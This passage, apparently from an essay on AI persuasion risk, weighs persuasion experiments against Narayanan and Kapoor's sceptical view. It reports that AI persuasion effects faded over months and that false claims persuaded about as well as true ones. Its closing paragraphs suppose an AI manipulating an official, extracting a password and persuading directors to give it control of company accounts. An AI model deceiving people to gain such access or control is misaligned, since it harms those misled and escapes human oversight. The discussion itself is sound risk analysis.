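This counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that speed seldom matters outside games. However, people talk at about 150 words a minute, more than four times as fast as the debaters typed, so the AI's lead might be smaller in a spoken conversation. The researchers also paid the participants to take part, and the persuaders were strangers to them. An official can stop reading, and may trust an old colleague more than a chatbot.

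In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders came from a company that had raised money for the charity for years. Participants gave an average of about 7p more after talking to them than after an unrelated chat, and 21p more after talking to the AI. This shows that AI can change what people do as well as what they say, but Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to the £20 test applies even more strongly to a £1 bonus.

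Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed participants from the first three experiments five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. People from the donation experiment received another £1, and neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on how much of it they donated.

An AI that needed an official's support for years would therefore probably have to keep talking to her. One commenter on Heninger and Johnson's article finds this mildly reassuring, because a retreat in the countryside might then free someone from an AI's influence. But many people consult an AI every day, and nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate. Some acts also have permanent results. The charity kept the money from the first round of donations, and an AI that obtains a password doesn't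 need the person who revealed it to stay persuaded.

No experiment has tested whether AI is better than skilled humans at persuading people to do themselves serious harm, and researchers couldn't ethically run one. Such persuasion is possible, since fraudsters persuade people to hand over their savings. If an AI were only as persuasive as a good fraudster, Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction would hold, but the AI could still talk to a million people at once.

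The prediction also leaves out people who are mistaken about their own interests. In the policy experiments, inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and participants' sense that it had made things up. An AI that wanted control of a company's accounts would only have to convince the directors that giving it control would make them more money, which might be true for the first few years.
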